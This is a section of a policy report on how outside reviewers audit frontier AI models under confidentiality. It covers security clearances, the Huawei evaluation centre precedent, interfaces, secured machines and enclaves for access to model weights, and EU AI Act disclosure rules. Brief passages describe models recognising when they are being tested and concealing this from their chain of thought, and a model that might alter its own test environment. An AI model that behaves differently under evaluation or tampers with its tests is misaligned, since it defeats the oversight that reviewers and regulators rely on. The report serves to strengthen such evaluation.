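For contractors seeking Top Secret clearance, the process takes 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and another 126 for officials to reach a decision. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported the contractor figures from a DCSA presentation. They are the best guide for a private reviewer, because the government-wide figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) include a large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026).

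These averages are approximate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found the official data too unreliable for proper oversight.

The detailed UK figures in the table are older and come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). When asked for current averages in November 2025, the minister Dan Jarvis said only that the vetting service was meeting its targets, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025). He gave much the same answer in April 2026.

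Clearance delays are long compared with the reviews. METR received its first Anthropic risk report on 20 August 2025 and finished its third review 250 days later. A contractor who began the Top Secret process on the day the first report arrived would, on average, have been cleared a week before METR finished the third review.

Reviewers need clearances before a review starts, and the quickest way to ensure this is to hire people who already hold them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that moving a vetted person to a new post within the US Department of War takes up to two days. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can also grant an interim Secret clearance after some initial checks if the applicant proves US citizenship.

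### Which evidence needs a clearance

Tests of weapons knowledge are the clearest case for using cleared reviewers. Public questions about nuclear weapons show only whether a model knows what is already public. A harder test needs questions about the steps that governments keep secret. Its answer key is secret, and a transcript containing a correct answer may have to be secret too. Similar problems arise with some biological tests, and with cyber tests built on software flaws that an intelligence agency has found but not disclosed.

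Reviewers may also need a clearance to see intelligence about who is trying to steal models. They can attack a developer's defences without that intelligence, but whether those defences are good enough depends partly on who else is attacking and how. RUSI reports that a US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government previews of certain models before release, and that a classified threshold determines which ones. A reviewer without a clearance therefore can't check whether a developer has put forward the right models.

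Most confidential safety material, such as unredacted risk reports, training records and staff interviews, belongs to the developer and isn't classified, so a security clearance gives nobody the right to see it. The developer has to grant access by contract, except where the law requires it to inform a regulator. But a developer can't give reviewers permission to read a classified test, so someone who runs one on an unreleased model needs a clearance to see the questions and a contract to use the model.

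Problems that cleared reviewers find can be hard to fix if the developer has no cleared staff. When a model fails a classified test, the developer may learn that it failed but not which questions it answered or how.

### How the UK and US institutes work

Government testers can combine classified information with developers' confidential material. The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI test models under agreements with developers and have no regulatory power to demand access. This may make developers more willing to grant it, since RUSI says companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

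CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, with agreements that cover tests before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests can take place in classified environments. JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the companies will supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from across the federal government will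 take part.

In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has also been open about a failure during its own tests, the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

The public will probably learn less from tests in classified environments. A detailed score could tell a hostile government which model is worth stealing, so readers can expect at most a general statement, like a clean team's but with less explanation. RUSI also notes that both institutes have moved from safety towards national security. Reviewers with that focus have more reason to examine weapons knowledge closely than to check whether a company followed its own release procedure.

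### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The closest precedent for using vetted reviewers to inspect a company's secrets comes from telecommunications. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplies equipment for British phone and broadband networks, and the UK government regards the use of this equipment as a security risk. Under an arrangement between Huawei and the government, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff examine Huawei's products, including their source code, the human-readable text of the software.

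The centre belongs to a Huawei subsidiary and agrees its annual budget with Huawei. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsors the staff's clearances and approves the programme of work. The staff need Developed Vetting, which typically takes six months, and new recruits work under escort until they have it. At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff.

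A board has overseen the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) since 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs it, a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from government and the telecoms industry. The board reports each year to the UK's National Security Adviser. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), which covers 2020, details what this arrangement could establish.

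The board hired the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. Auditors with Developed Vetting examined the centre's finances, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting. They concluded that the safeguards had worked, with four lapses:

- The letter in which Huawei gave the centre's managing director authority over money and staff had expired in late December, and Huawei was late in replacing it.
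- Three staff had no clearance, one of them after more than a year. The board said that none of them had seen sensitive data.
- The centre had missed monthly planning updates.
- Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late.

The board agreed that the audit would not cover the staff's technical skill or who could get into the building and its computers. The audit was good evidence that Huawei didn't steer the work through budgets or hiring, but it didn't show whether Huawei could read the centre's files.

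The centre issued 30 reports in 2020, even though lockdowns reduced the time staff could spend in its secure offices. Huawei fixed all the flaws the centre reported that year. It had also finished fixing critical ones found in 2019, and rewrote some of the faulty code.

The board could not vouch for the way Huawei wrote software, and found no overall improvement during 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected. In the previous year's report, it could give only limited assurance that the long-term risks were under control, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Converge Digest reports that the board had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its planned reforms.

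The reviewers also had to establish that the source code they inspected matched the software on the equipment. Equipment runs compiled code, which people can't easily read. If it doesn't match the source code, even a perfect inspection of the source code reveals little about the equipment. The NCSC expected Huawei to show a clear link between the two, which the board calls "binary equivalence". After ten years of inspections, Huawei did this for eight product versions in 2020 and promised it for all official releases to UK carriers from that December. Reviewers of AI models face the same problem when a company releases a different checkpoint from the one they tested.

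Another government's decisions also affected the centre's work. In 2019 the US put Huawei on a list of companies subject to trade restrictions, which reduced the centre's productivity. In July 2020 the NCSC advised network operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because it feared that tighter US rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some of them. That November, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company as the only way to keep it running.

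The UK published the 2021 report in full. All the board's members, including Huawei's, had agreed on the text and decided that it needed no confidential annex. No later report has appeared. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, citing the Telegraph, attributes this to a decision by Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary.

A government would probably need similar leverage to copy the model for AI. Huawei accepted the centre because it wanted British customers, and the UK government made the centre's work a condition of keeping Huawei's equipment in the networks. An AI developer has little reason to house and fund vetted inspectors unless a government attaches a similar condition to something the developer wants.

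### Should deep audits require clearances?

Some audits would give reviewers years of access to every model's internals and to the training data, so a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit one of them. Government vetting draws on records a private employer can't see, and in the US automated record checks continue after a clearance is granted. Leaking classified information is also a crime. The government could brief cleared reviewers on current threats, and they could look for the methods spies are using.

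In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, mostly in the US. They found that public bodies do more of the work when the information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify, and the risks are uncertain and could seriously harm outsiders. Since advanced AI fits that description, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests, and that private firms do more of the black-box tests under public supervision. The study didn't measure which ways of dividing the work produce better audits.

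Requiring clearances for every deep audit would be a mistake. Most of what the reviewers would see isn't classified, so the special penalties for leaking classified information wouldn't apply. A cleared reviewer who sold a developer's training method could face a trade secrets charge, and so could an uncleared one. If the government classified the method to close this gap, the developer's own engineers would need clearances to keep using it. While the method is unclassified, the developer can let hundreds of uncleared employees read the same documents as the reviewers, so vetting ten reviewers removes only a small part of the risk.

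Requiring clearances would also exclude many good reviewers. Non-citizens can't get a US clearance, apart from a rare limited authorisation. RUSI describes how blunt nationality limits can be. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it couldn't easily apply the order. Taken literally, the order would also have stopped British staff at AISI from testing the models.

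Experienced AI reviewers are scarce. The Huawei centre employed only about 40 people to examine one company's products, and it expected trouble hiring in 2021 because demand for security specialists exceeded supply. A review organisation could avoid waiting for clearances by hiring people who already had them, but they would come mostly from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors, and few of them might have trained a large model.

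Clearances also give the government power over reviewers, because it decides who gets one and can revoke it. The unpublished Huawei reports show that it can also withhold awkward findings. The government may not be neutral either. RUSI recounts that the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. A reviewer who depends on that government for a clearance might find it harder to contradict it about a company it favours or dislikes.

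A team that mixes cleared and uncleared reviewers avoids most of these drawbacks. One or two cleared members, or a government institute, can run the classified tests and receive the threat briefings. They then give the rest of the team an agreed conclusion, such as "the model passed the nuclear test" or "the company's defences don't match the current threat". The others can review the training records, transcripts and decision documents under contract. They have to take the classified conclusion on trust, but they can question everything else.

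### Background checks instead

A developer can run its own checks on the majority of reviewers, who hold no clearance. The UK's Baseline Personnel Security Standard is a reasonable template, although it was designed for people who handle government assets. The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work and employment history, and checks for unspent criminal convictions (those that the law still requires people to disclose). This needs no sponsor or cleared building. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) uses an intermediate arrangement, in which research workers without a clearance fill in a form and Dstl screens them.

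A company's check is weaker than a security clearance because the company can't search MI5's records, so it may approve somebody MI5 already suspects. A developer that is particularly worried about espionage could ask a government institute to carry out the sensitive part of the review.

Private checks are better suited in another respect, because government vetting is meant to identify people who might betray the state, while developers also worry about a loyal citizen who takes their methods to a competitor. The rule in US patent cases that experts disclose their recent clients addresses that risk directly. A developer could combine it with the baseline checks and the narrow ban on training work for rivals. Staff who will work inside the company for months need further approval.

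Neither kind of vetting helps when a thief steals an honest reviewer's login, so a developer that lets reviewers work on its weights needs protection that doesn't depend on anybody's character.

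## Giving access to model weights without handing them over

Reviewers can usually study a model's internals without having a copy of it. They can run certain operations on the weights and see the results while the weights stay on protected machines. Developers can offer an interface with a fixed list of operations or set up a secured computer on their own premises. They can also use an enclave, which runs the reviewer's tests on the weights without showing the tests to the developer or the weights to the reviewer.

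Reviewers want this kind of access partly because models have become better at noticing when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) shares METR's concern that a model may not reveal this in its chain of thought, and argues that outside reviewers therefore need to see its internals. One useful technique is steering, in which the tester adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. A tester might use this to weaken the model's suspicion that it is being tested, then repeat the test. Apollo gives the testing of Claude Mythos Preview as an example.

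### Why results can leave and raw internals cannot

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The reviewer collects 10,000 prompts, half of each kind, averaging 500 tokens. At one layer, the model computes 8,192 numbers per token, each stored in two bytes. That layer's raw activations take up 10,000 × 500 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 82 GB.

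The reviewer uses this data to train a probe, which here is a single list of 8,192 numbers called a direction. To score a token, the reviewer multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the list and adds the results. A high score means the model is probably treating the prompt as a test. The direction is about 16 kB, one five-millionth the size of the raw activations.

The developer can therefore keep the activations on its own machines and release only the direction. A 1 MB limit for the whole review would allow about 60 directions, or the raw activations of only 61 tokens, roughly 45 words of text. Raw activations need protection because they contain much more information about the model than its answers do, and a rival could use them to train an imitation.

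Small outputs can still reveal secrets. The direction contains 8,192 numbers, which reveals the width of the layer, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that even the size of a model can be highly sensitive. To hide the width, a developer can keep the direction inside as well and release only the scores. A dishonest reviewer could also disguise text as numbers, and 16 kB can hold about five typed pages. A size limit therefore needs to be combined with an agreement on exactly what program produces the output.

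### An interface with chosen operations

With structured access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and gives reviewers a list of operations they can request. The servers reject all other requests, so a thief with a stolen login could do only what the list allows. They also log every call and count how much data each account has taken out.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, include "de facto white-box" access among their access levels, meaning that reviewers can do white-box work without holding the weights. A 2026 design from Pour Demain, an AI policy organisation in Brussels, allows four operations:

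- recording activations
- steering
- calculating gradients for an input
- seeing which experts the model uses (many large models contain sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token)

Through such an interface, the reviewer in the example would submit the prompts, mark which ones are tests, and ask for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes them from the rest. The reviewer would then have the interface subtract that direction from the activations during a safety test. If the model misbehaved more often, its earlier good results would have depended partly on detecting the test.

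Some of the software already exists. The UK's AISI has published vllm-lens, a library that uses small programs called hooks to copy a model's activations as each layer runs. A developer would still have to add the limits, logs and approval process, but could then reuse the interface for every review.

The reviewer has to trust the developer, which can read every prompt and so learn the test questions. The developer also controls which model answers, and the experiment by Goyal and colleagues on swapped answers shows how hard a substitution can be to detect from outside. A fixed list of operations also limits reviewers who find something unexpected and need an analysis the list doesn't include.

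### A secured machine on the developer's premises

Reviewers who expect to change their methods as they go need a computer they can program. The developer can put one in a locked room, load the model onto it, and disconnect it from the internet and the company's other systems. Staff inspect the reviewers' code before loading it, mainly to make sure it cannot copy the weights to another device. Results leave by a single route, after a check like the one at a statistical agency's research data centre.

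This arrangement gives reviewers the most freedom. They can try unusual kinds of fine-tuning, search for harmful inputs for days at a time, and fix a broken test without asking the developer to change an interface. But being on the premises doesn't guarantee such access, as the investigators at OpenAI's offices found.

The weights are safe only if the physical controls are at least as strict as those of a reading room. The reviewers' tests are less protected, because the developer owns the machine and can read whatever the reviewers load. Reviewers can bring questions they don't plan to reuse, or save their best tests for an enclave.

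Reviewers also have to check that the machine holds the right model. They can send the same few hundred prompts to this copy and to the public version, with randomness turned off in both, and compare the answers. Close agreement is good but not conclusive evidence, since two checkpoints from the same training run may differ only on rare inputs. The comparison is impossible for a model that the company hasn't released.

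On-site review costs more than review through an interface. A model with several hundred billion weights needs a server with about eight of the most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most large models), and the review occupies it for weeks. The developer also has to pay a supervisor, and the reviewers have to travel.

### An enclave session, step by step

An enclave reduces how much the two sides must trust each other. It is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator can't read its contents. The chip signs statements about the software it is running, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. It encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key that it creates for each session. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, the aim is that users need to trust only the hardware and the software inside the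 enclave, not the machine owner's operating system.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a full procedure for testing a secret model with secret questions. The two sides first agree on the test. Each can give the other a mock version of its material, such as invented questions in the right format, so both can write and debug their code. One side then rents the machine, which lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other privileges. The session has six steps:

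1. The machine measures its software. Each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, even by one character.
2. Both sides carry out remote attestation. The chip signs a report containing the hashes. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report.
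3. The developer releases the keys. The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, so each side can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. In the version in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the developer sends the key to the encrypted weights only after attestation succeeds, and the weights are readable only in protected memory. The reviewer sends the test questions over a similar connection.
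4. The enclave runs the test. Nothing runs until both sides have approved the code. If one side wants to hide part of its code, a program confirms that the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The software checks the output. It releases only the agreed results, and only to the people named in the agreement. A test of the model's internals also needs a size limit here.
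6. The parties destroy the session. The enclave shuts down, the software deletes whatever is left, and the chip discards the memory key.

The hashes in the second step are useful only if someone knows which software they identify. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to build the software from public source code in a way that always produces the same file. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare hashes. Reviewers who can't do this themselves can ask an expert they trust, and one honest expert is enough to expose a substitution.

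### What each side can verify

The procedure gives the developer and the reviewer different assurances.

| | What it can verify | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The enclave runs the approved software; the software sends out only the agreed outputs | The outputs themselves don't carry hidden information; the hardware works as the maker claims |
| Reviewer | The approved test ran, and the results are unaltered; the developer can't read the questions | The weights are those of the right model, unless the software also hashes them; the hardware works as the maker claims |

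To confirm which model is under test, the approved software can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the signed results. A developer can publish the hash of its model on release day, since a typical hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the weights. If the hash from the enclave matches the published one, the reviewer has tested that exact file.

A match doesn't prove that customers are using the same file, a problem that Huawei's reviewers also faced. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes recording signed test results in a public registry, so that users can check whether the model they are using passed. This only works if the service that customers use also produces attestation reports.

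Compressing the weights to save money also changes their hash, even if the model behaves almost identically, but removing a safety filter does not. A reviewer who wants to certify the product should therefore have the software record the filters, standing instructions and settings alongside the weights.

### What has been built

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support enclaves. The trial used GPT-2, a small, old model with published weights, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret tests.

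The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes writing, reviewing and approving the code. At the time, the researchers had no way to hide the model's design from the other side. The trial was useful evidence that two organisations could agree on a joint test, but neither had any secrets at stake.

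In two pilots in August 2026, Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, with secret questions in an enclave on its cloud service. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a review organisation, used prompts that MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls the protection of real secrets on both sides the central milestone that the 2024 trial had missed.

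Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, wrote for Google DeepMind that Google could not see the prompts and the reviewers could not see the weights. The technical paper shows that the protection for the reviewers was weaker than this suggests:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and the engineers couldn't rewrite it in time. AVERI could not inspect all of it, but accepted the arrangement.
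- Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the software and compare hashes.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to read the data. In the pilots, Google was both the cloud company and the developer whose model was under test, so AVERI was relying partly on Google for protection against Google. A cloud company with no interest in the result would have been a better host, although Google would then have had to send its weights to another company's machines.

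The pilots also tested only the model's answers, and no reviewer looked at its internals. Trask and colleagues published no test scores. The model was small enough to run on one GPU.

### Looking inside a model in an enclave

Pour Demain tried the harder task of examining a model's internals. Its researchers ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs inside an enclave and used vllm-lens to record activations. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the demonstration put no company secrets at risk.

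McCann-Sayles and Verma published the most detailed account of the results. They work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave service, and so have an interest in showing that it works well. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar design, is more cautious. It says the enclave hardware is ready for production use but the layer for examining models still has to be built and tested. Its design combines an enclave with a standard interface for measurements and an output route that limits what can leave.

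Using the enclave added 6.7 per cent to GLM-5.1's running time in normal operation, and 33.4 per cent when the researchers recorded activations. Tinfoil also published timings that appear to come from a second model:

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Slower mode, no recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
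| Slower mode, with recording | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The slower mode explains most of the difference. GPUs normally replay a recorded sequence of instructions, which saves them from waiting for the main processor at each step. The hooks in vllm-lens don't run during a replay, so the researchers had to turn replay off. Without it, the GPUs exchange many more messages with the main processor, and the enclave has to encrypt each one. Tinfoil thinks future software could use the slower mode only for the layers under study.

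The percentages understate how much looking inside a model slows it down. In the table, compared with standard software alone, switching to the slower mode and recording activations makes a job take 3.5 times as long without an enclave and almost five times as long with one. With an enclave, a test that normally takes one hour would take nearly five. That is a minor delay in a review lasting 20 business days, but the slowdown would matter more for a long search that needs millions of model runs.

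The commonly quoted overhead for simpler tests is below 5 per cent. That figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and neither OpenMined's trial nor the Google pilots reported their own measurement.

OpenMined and Pour Demain want a European pilot with a leading AI developer, and argue that the remaining obstacles are institutional. They're probably right that price is not an obstacle, but the technical case is incomplete because no trial has combined secret weights, secret questions and access to the model's internals. The Google pilots had the first two, and Pour Demain's demonstration had the third. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and the ones in use.

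Developers may close part of the gap for their own reasons. The security firm Irregular reports that the research organisation RAND strongly recommends enclaves, where available, for models that need protection from national governments. Anthropic has studied enclaves as a way to protect both weights and customer data, but described its work as too early to forecast. A company that already ran its models in enclaves would have much less to build for a reviewer.

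### What the protections miss

Enclaves hide what reviewers do from the developer's monitors as well as from its staff. In the AVERI pilot, the prompts covered chemical and biological weapons, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. This secrecy is reasonable for a trusted institute, but a dishonest reviewer could use it to obtain dangerous instructions from a model with its safeguards off. The developer and reviewer can reduce the risk by approving a monitor that runs inside the enclave and reports only how many requests fell outside the agreed topics.

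A reviewer who fine-tunes a model to remove its safety training and find hidden abilities also creates a more dangerous model. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an add-on file, which might be 1 GB for a 1 TB model. Under the daily limit of 1 GB used earlier, copying the weights would take almost three years, but copying the add-on would take a day. The add-on would be useless on its own, but anyone who later stole the weights could use it to remove the safeguards. Add-ons and fine-tuned copies should therefore never leave the machine, and the developer should confirm their deletion at the end of the session.

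Attestation describes the software when it starts. Trask and colleagues speculate that it could also help with tests of hacking ability, because a model that altered its own test environment would change the hash and the enclave would stop. That would require fresh measurements throughout the test because, as their paper notes, an administrator could log in and change the code after the machine has issued its report. An enclave also does not stop a model from attacking outside systems through an open connection, so cyber tests still need the sandbox rules that Anthropic adopted after the 2026 break-ins.

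Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the hardware maker. The lowest layers of software on the chip are secret, and a manufacturer that mishandled its signing keys would undermine every attestation report that depended on them. But Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for all customers, which makes it hard for the machine's operator to use them against one reviewer. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also broken enclave protections. Reviewers who want to hide their tests from the developer should therefore avoid using a machine in the developer's building, and developers should be equally wary of one in the reviewer's building.

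Size is another limit, because the largest models have trillions of weights and need many GPUs, and engineers have to protect the connections between the GPUs as well as the chips themselves. The 2024 trial's researchers warned that the pattern of communication in a large cluster could reveal details of a model's design. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* announces a research programme on protecting weights without slowing models down too much.

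### Choosing a route

The choice depends mainly on what the reviewer and the developer each need to hide. An interface is usually enough when the developer may see the questions and nobody disputes which model is answering. The case for an enclave is strongest when leaked questions would lose their value, as with a government's weapons-related test questions. If the questions are classified, the government would also have to approve the machine. On-site work is best for exploratory research and for unusual kinds of fine-tuning, where reviewers will often need to rewrite their code.

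A review of the claim that a model is below its developer's biological-risk threshold could use all three kinds of access. The reviewer might first use an interface to train a probe on harmless biology questions and check whether the model holds back in tests. An institute could then run its secret questions in an enclave hosted by a company that neither side controls. If the results were close to the threshold, the reviewer could try to bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning a copy on the developer's premises, under supervision. The reviewer would leave with scores and a written account of the methods, and the developer would keep the weights, the activations and the fine-tuned copy.

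## Disclosing confidential safety material to regulators

The arrangements described so far depend on the developer's consent, but a regulator can demand material by law and fine a company that refuses. The company then needs to know what it must send, who will read it, and whether a journalist could obtain it. The EU has the widest powers, while US states mostly require reports and have few ways to check them.

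### What the EU can ask for

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, a shorter account for businesses that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the principle behind these tiers as sending sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

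Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. A signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, its safety framework and a report on each model's risks. It submits both unredacted unless a national security law requires deletions. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The public gets at most a summary without the sensitive details.

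The code's commitment to independent outside testing has two exceptions. A company can skip the testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. Since so few organisations do this work, the second exception could excuse many companies.

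The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that when the AI Office has doubts about a company, it prefers to start with an informal discussion, which it calls a technical compliance dialogue, and turns to its formal powers if that fails.

The first formal power is a request for information under *Article 91*, which lets the European Commission ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. This is broad enough to cover an outside reviewer's unpublished report if the developer has a copy. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

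The second power is to evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or when the AI Office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts.

A company that ignores a request, misleads the Commission or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

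### How far an evaluation can go

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. No invited reviewer is known to have had this much access. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, could not search its systems themselves.

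The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission could not justify demanding weights just to check a training summary. Within that limit, the company must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also specify minimum speeds, so a company cannot technically comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

The Commission can also order the developer to turn off logging of what the evaluators do. The regulation allows this only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Turning off the logs stops the developer from reading the evaluators' test questions, as it can when reviewers use interfaces or secured machines. But logs also help a developer notice a thief using an evaluator's login. The Commission could keep its own log and give the developer the relevant entries after a suspected break-in.

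The regulation's rules on independence may exclude some of the best-qualified experts. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR has agreements with several developers, and so do most organisations that have tested unreleased models. The rule doesn't bar them automatically, but the company can object in writing. The Commission must also assess an expert's information security before appointing them and can dismiss an expert whose security becomes inadequate.

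These powers are better suited to checking a model than a company's conduct. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists information requests and evaluations for models, but mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. An official checking whether a company's monitors cover all internal use would therefore depend heavily on documents, with the threat of a fine for false ones. Employees may also provide information. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations.

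### The first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent AI companies its first information requests later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is more plausible than Mondaq's date of 29 August, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th.

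One set of requests covered safety: how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor their use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading because a company may ignore a "simple" request about some AI systems, but Article 91 obliges the maker of a general-purpose model to answer.

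The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke about requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the two companies had received questions about the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. The subjects match those of the August safety requests, so these may be the same letters. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

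Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, but the break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, and some of the models had not been released. If it does not, the EU's powers are weakest over internal use, which METR considers a serious source of risk.

### Who else can read what the EU holds

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. The clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, makes an exception for the cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, including journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. The authorities must also secure the data against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. They can share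 confidential material with authorities in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

More people gain access if the Commission decides to pursue a fine. The accused company then has a right to see the evidence, and some of it may come from a competitor. The implementing regulation handles this much as a merger clean team would:

- The company itself receives the documents that the Commission's preliminary findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out.
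- A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the whole file without redactions, but they can't pass its contents to the company. The Commission may require them to read some documents on its premises.
- If one of these advisers takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have access to the file.
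- In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers.

The three-year rule is weaker than the bar in US patent cases, because it requires advisers to report a new job but doesn't forbid them from taking it. Companies should also think before volunteering material, because the regulation treats anyone who supplies a document voluntarily as having agreed that others may see it under these rules.

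The Commission can set a deadline for the company to mark each confidential passage, justify the marking, and supply a redacted version with a short description of every deletion. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but the order cannot take effect for at least another week, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene.

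A strict deadline also discourages excessive secrecy, since every deletion needs a reason. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming basic system features as trade secrets.

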